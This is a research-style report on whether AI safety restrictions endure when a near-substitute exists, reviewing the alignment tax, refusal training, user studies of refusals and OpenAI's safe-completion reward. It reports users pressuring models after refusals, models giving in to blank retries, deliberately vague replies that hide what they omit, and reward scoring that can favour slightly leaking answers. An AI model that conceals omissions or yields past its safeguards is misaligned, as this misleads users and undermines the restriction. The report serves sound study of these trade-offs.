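# Do safety restrictions on AI last because a cheap near-substitute is available?

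## The claim, its origin and how it can be tested

Companies and governments limit what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do and who may use them. A chatbot may decline to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. A company may offer its strongest model only to approved customers, and a government may ban the export of the chips used to run such models. In this report, "restriction" means any such limit, whether it comes from training, filters, company policy or law.

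Restrictions on AI come under pressure because somebody usually wants what they block. Users rephrase a request until it gets through, or take it to another product. Developers have reason to loosen their rules when they lose customers, and governments to repeal theirs when they fear falling behind. One view is that a restriction lasts mainly when users and developers can still get most of the value of what it blocks in a less harmful form.

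That less harmful form is a near-substitute, a permitted option that gives people most of the value of the restricted one. Its retained value is the share of the original value it still provides, which varies from person to person. For example, a chatbot that explains how nerve agents act on the body, but not how to make them, gives a toxicology student nearly all of the original value and a would-be poisoner almost none.

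A restriction holds if it stays in force and people follow it, without withdrawal, weakening or wide evasion. In practice this means different things for different parties:

- For users, it means that few of them trick the system into answering or get the same thing elsewhere.
- For developers, it means that they keep the safeguard in the product at its original strength, including when a competitor ships without one.
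- For governments, it means that the rule stays on the books, that officials apply it, and that the companies or states under it comply.

A restriction can last even while people still do what it forbids. A company may keep a filter in place for years while many of its former customers do the forbidden thing with an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can run and alter it.

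The claim is also causal. It is true only if restrictions with a near-substitute last because of the substitute, and would have failed more often without it. People may like a substitute, and it may reduce harm, without affecting whether the restriction lasts.

### A question on a web forum

The sharpest version of the idea comes from a comment on LessWrong, a forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. In *What does it take to ban a thing?* (May 2023), the user qbolec looked at how societies came to ban child labour, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals. qbolec disclaimed any expertise and had read about one article on each case, but concluded that actors opposed a ban for as long as it threatened their profits and backed it once they stood to gain.

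A commenter then asked whether regulation had ever banned or seriously held back a technology that "spits out piles of gold" and had no good alternative, meaning one that kept at least 90% of the value and avoided most of the downsides. The discussion under *What does it take to ban a thing?* also included the idea that narrow AI, built for particular tasks, could substitute for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level abilities or better. Narrow AI might yield so much that people would be content to wait for the riskier AGI. One commenter doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between safe narrow systems and more profitable general ones, and expected interested parties to rationalise crossing it. Another thought the potential of cheap, ubiquitous narrow AI was hugely underrated.

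This is weak evidence for a general law. The comment is a question, and the 90% is a round number that nobody measured. The claim is also hard to refute as worded, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the technology was not so lucrative or that some alternative was good enough. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to estimate the value of the restricted technology, and the share of that value the substitute provides, before they check whether the restriction held.

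### How developers train a model to refuse

For AI systems, the size of that share depends partly on how the developer builds the restriction. The developer first pretrains a language model, adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next piece of text well. At this stage the model does not reliably decline any request. It learns to do so in later training. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, listed the usual steps of that training in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

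In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the best. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer by estimating how much people would prefer it. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If people preferred a refusal to a recipe for explosives, the model becomes more likely to refuse. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version, so that the model does not lose its other skills.

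Newer methods vary the training procedure. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety. It then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and applies several rewards that can be checked directly.

The result is a tendency learned from examples, and it errs in both directions. The model may refuse a harmless question that resembles a harmful one (a false positive), or answer a harmful question that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. In place of the harmful answer, the developer can choose to reward either a hard refusal, which declines and offers nothing else, or a safe-completion, which gives as much help as the safety policy allows.

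Many developers add a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and replies and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Because the classifier is separate from the main model, developers can quickly add, tighten, loosen or remove it without retraining that model.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax", which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra developer time, computing power or loss of performance that comes with making an AI system aligned (roughly, making it do what people intend) instead of building an unaligned one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to total, where safety makes the system useless and the choice is between an unsafe system and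 none. For anything in between, Christiano saw two approaches, which were to make the relevant actors willing to accept the tax or to reduce it. The claim about near-substitutes is in effect that the second approach works.

Leike divides the tax into lost performance, the expense of the safety work, and delay before release. Lost performance is the easiest to define. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a general test before safety training minus its score afterwards. Leike prefers to measure how much extra computing the safer model needs to get back to the old score, because this is closer to a measure of money. By his measure, a model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a 100% tax, since it uses twice as much computing.

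The measured tax is sometimes large enough to matter and sometimes negative. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested models that were trained first for reasoning and then for safety. The reasoning training made the models less safe, and the safety training restored their safety but weakened their reasoning. By contrast, Leike reports that people on average preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to GPT-3, which lacked that training, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Leike adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which might carry a tax of their own. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures something close to that tax by counting only how much less useful safety training makes answers to harmless requests.

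*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of when the tax should be small. It assumes that a model represents safety and each of its capabilities as directions in a mathematical space. The tax rate, τ, is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. It ranges from 0, where safety and capability are independent, to 1, where every gain in safety moves some capability. Training can shift the model only so far, and within that limit the share of the maximum safety gain that can be had without losing capability is √(1 − τ), so a rate of 0.19 would still leave 90%. Young also derives that part of the tax shrinks as models grow, while another part, which reflects real overlap between what safety and capability require, stays. If this is right, the capability lost to some restrictions will shrink with scale, while the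 loss from others never will.

There is much less support for the claim that a low tax makes a restriction last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) states as an untested premise that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques with a low tax. Leike argues that if two companies have equally capable models and only one has a performance tax, customers who care about the lost performance will move to the other. Leike's one example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and spread less widely. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. Leike also suggests that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market, because customers can switch so easily. This figure is not strictly comparable with the forum commenter's 90%, since Leike's is a difference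 in price and the commenter's is a share of value. Still, they support opposite conclusions, because a substitute that keeps 90% of the value may lose customers to a competitor that offers all of it.

### An illustrative inequality

A small model shows what the disagreement turns on. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Let V be the value that a user places on the restricted thing, and let s be the share of V that the near-substitute retains. Let c be the full cost of getting the restricted thing elsewhere, including effort, the risk of a penalty and any moral reluctance. A user who settles for the substitute gives up (1 − s)V. A user who goes elsewhere pays c. The user therefore accepts the restriction when

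(1 − s)V ≤ c

If V = 100 and c = 15, a user facing s = 0.9 gives up 10 and stays, because 10 is less than 15. At s = 0.5 the user gives up 50 and leaves. The user leaves once s falls below 1 − c/V, which is 0.85 here. The other rows below change one or more of these numbers.

| Situation | V | s | c | Given up: (1 − s)V | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitute | 100 | 0.9 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
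| Poor substitute | 100 | 0.5 | 15 | 50 | No |
| Poor substitute, strict enforcement | 100 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| No substitute, very strict enforcement | 100 | 0 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| Close substitute, easy access to a rival | 100 | 0.9 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Close substitute, far more valuable thing | 1,000 | 0.9 | 15 | 100 | No |
| No substitute, weak temptation | 10 | 0 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| User who wants the harm itself | 100 | 0 | 15 | 100 | No |

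Enforcement can make a restriction last without a substitute if it raises c above V. An unrestricted rival is a product outside the restriction that supplies the restricted thing. It lowers c, so a substitute that was once good enough can become inadequate even though it hasn't changed.

A substitute that provides 90% of a technology's value, V, is enough only if the cost of going elsewhere, c, is at least a tenth of V. The commenter asked about technologies that produce piles of gold. For those, V is so large that even the missing tenth may be worth breaking rules for. The more lucrative the technology, the closer to perfect the substitute has to be, unless c rises too.

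The last row is the most problematic for safety. For someone who wants the harm itself, s is close to zero however good the substitute looks to everyone else, so c is the only obstacle. A restriction can therefore satisfy nearly all of its users and still fail to stop the few people it was meant to stop. A substitute might help indirectly, by leaving fewer legitimate users with a motive to find and share workarounds, but that is a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

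The same inequality applies to developers and governments, but V and c stand for different things. For a developer, V is the revenue or capability at stake, and c is the harm from lawsuits, fines, bad publicity and resignations if it drops the safeguard. For a government, V is economic or military advantage, and c is the political and diplomatic damage from abandoning the rule. A substitute that satisfies users may do little to reduce a developer's incentive to drop the safeguard if a competitor earns more without it.

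### Other reasons why a restriction might hold

Each rival to the claim affects a different part of the inequality. Enforcement and social norms both raise c. The research group AI Impacts studied three technologies that people held back despite their value: geoengineering to cool the climate, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, and concludes that norms can deter strongly, especially when combined with enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have risked a fine, its standing in medicine, and possibly its existence.

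These look like the counterexamples the forum commenter asked for, but a defender of the claim could point to a substitute in both cases, since countries that reject nuclear power get electricity from other plants and vaccine developers can run ordinary trials. AI Impacts raises a different doubt, which it calls the biggest, about who could have captured the value. Much of the benefit of faster vaccines would have gone to the public, not the manufacturer. This is the weak-temptation explanation, in which V is large for society but small for whoever makes the decision. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore looks for cases in which an actor could expect to capture substantial value but held back because of harms to others. Such cases would count most heavily against the claim if they also lacked a near-substitute.

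Selection is closely related to weak temptation, since parties may agree only to restrictions that ask little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, criticize scholars who inferred from states' generally good compliance with treaties that enforcement matters little. They compare this inference to judging music-budget cuts by counting an orchestra's mistakes. An orchestra with less rehearsal time may play as cleanly as before because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and tend to sign those that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. In their model of two countries that start with 100% tariffs, the threat of a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of endless punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation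 to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts deepen.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI restrictions. A company that promises not to build something it never planned to build will keep its promise, and the promise will look durable. A near-substitute might break the link that Downs and colleagues describe by letting people change their behaviour a great deal while giving up little. Showing this requires restrictions on things that people demonstrably wanted.

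In the last rival explanation, the restriction comes first and leads people to develop the substitute. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found that the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals increased research on alternatives to them, contrary to the common account that substitutes were already available. Where this happens, a researcher who looks back years later will find both a lasting restriction and a good substitute, and may mistake which one led to the other. If restrictions lead to substitutes, a government need not wait for a substitute before imposing a restriction.

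The historical record is itself skewed. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists dozens of technologies that states or firms delayed or abandoned, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop more readily than the ones nobody built. They also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when the reason may have been risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. A sample of famous bans will therefore probably contain too few cases of restraint without a substitute, which would make the claim look better supported than it is.

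### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The best template for a test comes from research on copyright, a long-running restriction that coexists with widespread online piracy. In *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2015) studied events that changed either the legal option or the illegal one while leaving the other roughly unchanged. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group.

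Two of the events changed the availability of a legal substitute. In late 2007 the broadcaster NBC pulled its programmes from Apple's iTunes store in a contract dispute, and piracy of those programmes rose by 11% relative to other networks' shows. In July 2009 the network ABC put nine series on Hulu, a free streaming site with advertisements. Over the next four weeks, pirated downloads of recent episodes fell from about 354 to 209 a day per episode, a drop of 41%. Downloads of 62 series whose availability had not changed also fell, by 23%, because interest fades after broadcast. Hulu's estimated effect was a reduction of 15–20%.

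The other two events made piracy harder or riskier. France introduced warnings and then penalties for people who shared files illegally, and digital music sales there rose by 22–25% relative to five comparison countries. When the United States shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload in 2012, revenue from digital films rose by 6–10%.

Behaviour changed both when the substitute improved and when evasion became harder or riskier, as the inequality would suggest. The results do not show which matters more, since two of the studies counted downloads and the other two counted sales. Hulu, a free, legal and convenient option, removed only perhaps a fifth of piracy, although some downloaders may not have been able to use it. The studies measured effects on evasion over weeks or months, so they do not show whether copyright law itself would have lasted without iTunes.

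A similar test for AI would vary the substitute while keeping the filter and the penalties the same. A developer could randomly give some users a hard refusal and others a safe partial answer to the same blocked requests, then follow both groups for months. If the claim is right, the group with the substitute should try less often to get round the filter and switch less often to rivals. The difference between the groups should grow as rivals become easier to reach, until a rival is so convenient that no substitute can compete. If enforcement explains more than the substitute does, behaviour should change with the penalties, and if norms explain more, people should comply even where nobody could catch them.

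Nobody can randomise laws or company policies, so the evidence has to come from dates and comparisons. Demand for the restricted thing before the rule shows whether there was a real temptation to break it. Checking whether the substitute was on sale before the rule helps test for reverse causation, in which the restriction prompts the substitute. The comparison must also include restrictions that offered no substitute. If these hold as often as the others, under similar temptation and enforcement, then the substitute is not what made the others last.

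Satisfaction scores cannot settle this. Researchers often show people a refusal and a partial answer and ask which they prefer. The preference they find may be real, but a rating taken just after a reply doesn't measure what the person does next week, and in most such studies the participant has no rival product to turn to, so c cannot affect the result. Real customers can switch, but their ratings leave out the people who already have. Suppose 100 users rate a product 3.5 out of 5 on average, and the 30 least satisfied, who all gave it a 2, move to an unrestricted model. The average among those who remain rises to about 4.1, even though nearly a third of the original users now evade the restriction.

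## What users do after a refusal or a partial answer

Researchers have measured how often users stop writing after a refusal, how often they try again, and how much they prefer a partial answer to a refusal, but rarely in the same study.

### Ending the conversation

Comparing users who got refusals with users who got answers is misleading, because the two groups asked for different things. People who send risky prompts are less likely to keep writing, whatever the reply. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, dealt with much of this problem through a natural experiment. Language models choose words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for an invented episode, based on Disney's film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and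 complied once, and because the requests were identical, the difference was largely due to chance.

Kireyev measured whether users wrote again after a model's first reply in about 354,000 conversations with 15 models, drawn from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where visitors could pick a model from a list, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models.

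Exact repeats are too rare to carry the whole analysis, so the method also estimates two numbers for each prompt, based on its wording and its score on an automated moderation tool. One is e, the chance that the model refuses the prompt. The other is m, the chance that the user writes again if the model answers. The effect of refusal on the N conversations that began with one is then

effect = (1/N) × [ Σ (Y − m) over refusals − Σ (e / (1 − e)) × (Y − m) over answers ]

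where Y is 1 if the user wrote again and 0 otherwise. The first sum measures how far users fell short of the prediction after a refusal. The second corrects the prediction, giving most weight to answered prompts that the model was likely to refuse. In one of the nine refused *Encanto* conversations, m was 0.293 and the user never wrote again, so that conversation adds −0.293 to the first sum.

Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, listed in the table, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The table's two percentage columns are approximate because they are calculated from the effects and proportional drops that Kireyev reports. Vicuna is a family of open-weight chatbots.

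| Model and users | Would have written again after an answer | Wrote again after a refusal | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 33.9% | 16.5% | −17.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | 27.5% | 14.1% | −13.4 |
| Vicuna-33b | 29.6% | 17.7% | −11.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 version | 31.1% | 21.3% | −9.8 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 18.1% | 10.5% | −7.6 |
| Vicuna-13b | 29.6% | 22.5% | −7.1 |
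| GPT-4o, risky prompts only | 10.0% | 7.1% | −2.9 |

These effects are proportionally large, since a refusal prevented between a quarter and a half of the follow-up messages users would otherwise have sent. The other six combinations showed no clear effect, but two of them had little to detect. By the same arithmetic, only about 3% of the users GPT-4o-mini refused in general traffic, and about 2% of those GPT-4.1-mini refused, would have written again after an answer.

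The adjustment matters a great deal for some models. For the open-weight chatbot Koala-13b, the gap between refused and answered users fell from 21 points to about 3 once Kireyev accounted for what people had asked. A company that reads its own logs without such an adjustment may badly overestimate the downside of its safeguards.

These figures show only that a conversation ended, not that the user gave up. A user who opens a new chat and pastes in the same request counts as having stopped. This happened in WildChat. In one pair of conversations, the same internet address submitted the same prompt twice within a month, and the user abandoned the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it answered. In the three largest groups of risky WildChat prompts, roughly four in five of the closely matched pairs came from a single address. People also stop writing when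 they have what they came for, so the outcome doesn't measure satisfaction either.

In a side analysis of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev found that short refusals were associated with a loss of 16.6 points and long ones with a loss of 9.6. Long refusals have more room for reasons and alternatives, so the difference is in the direction we would expect if near-substitutes matter. However, the margins of error overlap, and refusal length was not randomly assigned.

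The logs also cover only English-language conversations with models from 2023 to 2025, and Kireyev warns that the users of both sites lean towards enthusiasts and testers. An unmeasured factor that affects both refusal and persistence could distort the results, although in six of the 13 combinations it would have to triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result.

### Trying again

Kireyev also had a language model classify what people wrote when they replied to a refusal. Across the 13 combinations, 78% of the non-empty messages retried or escalated the request. The equivalent figure after an answer was 89%, because people ordinarily follow up by repeating or refining what they asked. The tactics people used are a clearer sign of resistance than the retries. Attempts to trick or pressure the model into complying made up 19.5% of messages after a refusal and 6.5% after an answer, while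 complaints made up 8.1% and 1%. Only about a tenth of the messages after a refusal moved on to a new topic.

The most persistent users were those who sent risky prompts to GPT-3.5. Among them, too, 78% of non-empty follow-ups were retries or escalations, and 41% of all follow-ups were empty. Sending a blank message takes one keypress and makes the model generate another reply. When Kireyev spot-checked these conversations, the model had often gone on to produce what it had just refused. A refusal appeared to increase the chance that these users wrote again by 8.2 percentage points, although the uncertainty ranges from a 5.9-point decrease to a 22.2-point increase.

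This makes retention harder to use as a measure of success. A company that sees users stay after a refusal might conclude that they find the safeguard tolerable, when they are still trying to break it.

Kireyev did not break down the follow-ups by what the refusal offered, so it is unknown whether a partial answer would have calmed these users. The apparent increase in the GPT-3.5 group came entirely from short refusals, typically a line of boilerplate, while long refusals had almost no effect. This suggests that users may be quicker to try again when the first reply gives them nothing to read, but the estimates for both kinds of refusal are too imprecise to confirm it.

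### Choosing between a refusal and an answer

On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees replies from two models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these votes on single prompts. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, then trained a classifier on them that labelled the rest with about 88% accuracy.

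Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary replies won 36%. Against ordinary replies, ethical refusals won only 4%. Technical refusals, such as those citing a lack of access to live prices, won 16%. So users object partly to the reason for a refusal, not only to the missing answer. Ethical refusals did better when the prompt was plainly sensitive, and when the reply was detailed and engaged with the user's request.

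Chatbot Arena is close to the worst case for a restriction, because an unrestricted reply is already on the screen and choosing it takes no effort. Unsurprisingly, few people pick the refusal. But voting doesn't commit users to anything, so someone who prefers the other reply may still keep using the product that refused.

Pasch's figures also don't isolate the effect of a near-substitute. Pasch counted a reply that declined to discuss illegal drugs but offered to help with legal alternatives as a refusal, just like a reply that offered nothing. Pasch used a separate category for replies that voiced an ethical concern but still attempted the task, and left their effect on users to another study.

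### Five ways of replying

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared reply styles directly. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who rated 3,840 replies between them. Each participant put eight questions to mock chatbots and imagined a purpose for each, four harmless and four harmful. For instance, one participant might ask how to verify somebody's identity as a notary preparing for a signing, and another as an identity thief. The participant then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance in one of five styles:

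- A direct refusal declined and said nothing more.
- An explained refusal declined and gave a reason.
- A redirection declined and offered related, safer information.
- Partial compliance gave general information without usable detail, and never mentioned declining.
- Full compliance answered the question.

The table gives the average ratings, calculated from the effects that Zheng and colleagues report. All are on a scale from 1 to 7.

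| Reply style | Satisfaction | Would use again | Seemed transparent | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Partial compliance did much better than any style that openly declined. Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points, while partial compliance raised it by 1.11, an increase about 60% smaller. Participants still preferred full compliance, and the purpose they had imagined made almost no difference to any rating.

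These ratings allow a crude estimate of how much value each substitute retained. On a scale where a direct refusal is 0% and a full answer is 100%, partial compliance kept about 59% of the satisfaction, and redirection and explained refusal each kept just over 20%. Ratings don't measure economic value, but even the best-liked substitute fell well short of the 90% that the LessWrong commenter had in mind.

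The user's purpose barely affected the ratings, probably because no participant had any use for the answer. A real identity thief should find a vague answer almost worthless, while a notary might find it adequate. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the people safeguards are meant to stop. The experiment's questions were also mild, and included requests for classic jokes and an explanation of how vaccines work. A refusal to tell a joke may annoy people more than a refusal to describe a nerve agent, and this would exaggerate the advantage of the softer styles.

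Zheng and colleagues found that the nine language models they tested used partial compliance, the style people liked best after a full answer, less than other kinds of refusal. Training may be part of the reason. When they had six reward models score all five styles, partial compliance often came last among the refusals, and several of the reward models ranked direct refusal first when the purpose was harmful. Training a model against such scores will push it away from partial answers, even if the developer doesn't intend this.

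In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, most of them released in 2025 or 2026. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4%. Their refusals were usually explicit and often told users that the request was wrong. When the models softened a refusal, they most often did so by offering or providing a safer alternative. If users are less likely to retry when a refusal includes an alternative, Kireyev's older logs may overstate how often users of current models push back.

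### Partial answers that hide what they leave out

The success of partial compliance depends on a form of it that many people would consider dishonest. Zheng and colleagues describe it as deliberately vague or incomplete, and say that it creates "an illusion of compliance". They instructed GPT-4o not to say that its reply was limited or that it had declined part of the request. Participants rated these replies as slightly more transparent than explained refusals, in which the model openly said that it was withholding something and why. The transparency score evidently measures how open a reply seems, so concealment can raise it.

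It is therefore unclear why people liked these replies. They may have valued the general information, in which case a reply that admitted leaving something out would do nearly as well. Or they may not have noticed the omission, and the advantage could disappear once the chatbot admitted it. The experiment did not test a reply that gave the same information and also said what it left out. Redirection was the closest condition, and participants rated it 1.3 points lower for satisfaction. But redirection also moved away from the question and often gave less information about it, so the difference does not isolate the effect of admitting the omission.

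The two explanations have different consequences for the claim about near-substitutes. A user who gets most of what they wanted has little reason to go elsewhere, but one who only thinks they did will stay until they find out, perhaps when the vague instructions fail or another chatbot gives a fuller answer. They may then distrust the product's other answers. Ratings given right after each reply could not capture this.

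Concealing an omission can also be dangerous in itself. Somebody who asks which household chemicals are unsafe to mix may act on an incomplete answer if it is presented as complete. A safe-completion, a style of response for which OpenAI has collected its own human ratings, can instead give the safe part and include a note that the rest was left out.

### Explaining a refusal

A simpler option is to give the user only a reason. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, this raised satisfaction from 2.07 to 2.84 on the seven-point scale, so people still disliked the reply. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit lasts when refusals are repeated. Their 599 participants each read 18 questions with a chatbot's replies, some correct and some false. The chatbot gave zero, two or four refusals, depending on the group, and some groups saw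 a short reason with each refusal.

When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When there were four, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. A reason seems to make users somewhat more patient the first time or two, but much less so after that. This matters for users whose work repeatedly triggers the same filter, such as security researchers or novelists who write about violence.

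Participants in every group that saw refusals were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. People trusted the other answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused no more than those of one that never did, although Nahar and colleagues had expected that refusals might increase trust.

These refusals differ from safety refusals because the chatbot said that it lacked information or had found conflicting information. The votes in Pasch's study suggest that users mind this kind less than an ethical refusal, so explanations may do even less to restore satisfaction when the reason is a safety policy. But people might consider the risk of helping a poisoner a better reason than a lack of information. In either case the user still doesn't get what they asked for, and in both experiments the explanation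 recovered only a small part of the lost satisfaction.

### Moving to an unrestricted rival

None of these researchers tracked whether users switched to a competitor's product, or to a model on their own machine, after a refusal. Kireyev measured outcomes only up to the user's next message. Pasch's voters chose between two replies on one page, and the experiments gave participants no other service to switch to. WildChat records hashed IP addresses, which could be used to check whether refused users came back to that site, but not where else they went.

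The available evidence on switching is a survey and a statistical model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mainly through technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about their use, 82.4% had used at least two AI assistants in the previous six months. Switching takes these people very little effort because they already have the other product open or know how to use it. When asked about their greatest frustration, 15.3% named censorship, second only to made-up facts at 22.4%. The complaints were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

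Grok, xAI's chatbot, was the only product in the survey whose users rated content policy as their most important reason for choosing it. There were only 26 of these users, however, and they were no happier with their choice than other users were. They gave Grok an average of 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for ChatGPT and 3.80 for Claude among their own users. A looser policy attracts some customers, but many people evidently tolerate restrictions in a product they like. Five of the six respondents who had switched to Grok as their main assistant came from ChatGPT, but Awan and colleagues did not ask whether a refusal had prompted the move.

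In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how much users value the quality of a reply and how much they value avoiding a refusal. They then calculated the market shares that those preferences imply. In their model, companies with proprietary systems give better answers but refuse more often. Weaker open-source models can therefore compete for risky prompts, because some users would accept a worse answer to avoid a refusal.

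This suggests the rival is an imperfect substitute too. A user who leaves a strong restricted model for a weak unrestricted one gets the forbidden content at lower quality. That loss is one reason to stay, but it shrinks as open-weight models improve. Kireyev and Vitorino also estimate that requiring every developer to moderate equally could shift users towards the proprietary models, since no developer could then win customers by refusing less. Such a requirement would do little about models people have already downloaded.

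## Training a model to give the safe part of an answer

Developers can give users less reason to switch to an unrestricted rival by withholding less, as long as the extra help is of little use to someone who intends harm. OpenAI tries to do this with safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025.

### Two ways of asking about fireworks

OpenAI previously trained its models to answer a prompt in full if it seemed acceptable and to refuse if it didn't. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts about fireworks. Both asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained this way, for the same electrical specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. One prompt read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full and recommended components. The other was blunter,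 and o3 refused in a single sentence.

An attacker could have gotten help by using the first wording, while an honest fireworks technician who happened to use the second got nothing. Moving the boundary doesn't solve this, because a stricter one turns away more technicians and a looser one helps more attackers. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out that a model that refuses everything is safe, but that the company also wants it to be helpful.

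When given the engineering version, GPT-5 instead declined to provide the specifications, explained why, and referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and certified firing systems. It also offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier and a circuit template with the numbers left blank.

### The policy and the supervised stage

OpenAI sorts safety-related prompts into categories, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content and privacy. For each category it writes a policy that defines which replies are safe.

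The policy on wrongdoing changed along with the training. Previously, the model refused any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new policy rules out replies that would make a harmful act materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. The model may now give a broad overview of well-known methods that car thieves use, but not a working guide. If users state that they intend harm, it should refuse even general information that it would give to others.

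The near-substitute is therefore available partly because the rule is looser. Some replies that GPT-5 can give would have broken the earlier policy, however well OpenAI had trained the model.

The supervised stage builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about the written policy before it replies. OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a prompt and has a reasoning model consult it, write out its reasoning and then reply. Another model, which also has the policy, discards the examples with unsafe replies. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and reply without it. The examples teach the model to choose among three kinds of reply:

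- A direct answer deals with the whole request when it is harmless.
- A safe-completion gives general guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts the content but does not ban it.
- A refusal with redirection declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives when no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The reply is a refusal that includes a warning about the legal consequences and a suggestion to save up for the earbuds.

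### A reward for being both helpful and safe

In the reinforcement stage, the model writes replies to safety-related prompts and two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the reply fully complies with the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and somewhere in between for minor or borderline violations. (This s is unrelated to the share of retained value in the earlier inequality.) The helpfulness score, h, is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's broader interests with relevant alternatives and a clear explanation. The reward is the product of the two:

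r = h × s

Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores gives a dangerous answer zero, however helpful it is, whereas averaging them would give a very helpful one almost half the maximum score. A bare refusal also scores low because it is unhelpful, so training now discourages the hard refusals it used to encourage.

The next table gives invented scores for four replies to the same dual-use question.

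| Reply | Helpfulness, h | Safety, s | Reward, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Partial answer that leaks slightly | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The leaking answer gets the highest reward, so training would favour it over the safe one. The safe answer would get a higher reward only if the safety model scored the leak below about 0.71 (0.60 divided by 0.85). A small difference in how severely the safety model grades minor violations can therefore decide whether the trained model learns to stop at the boundary or slightly past it.

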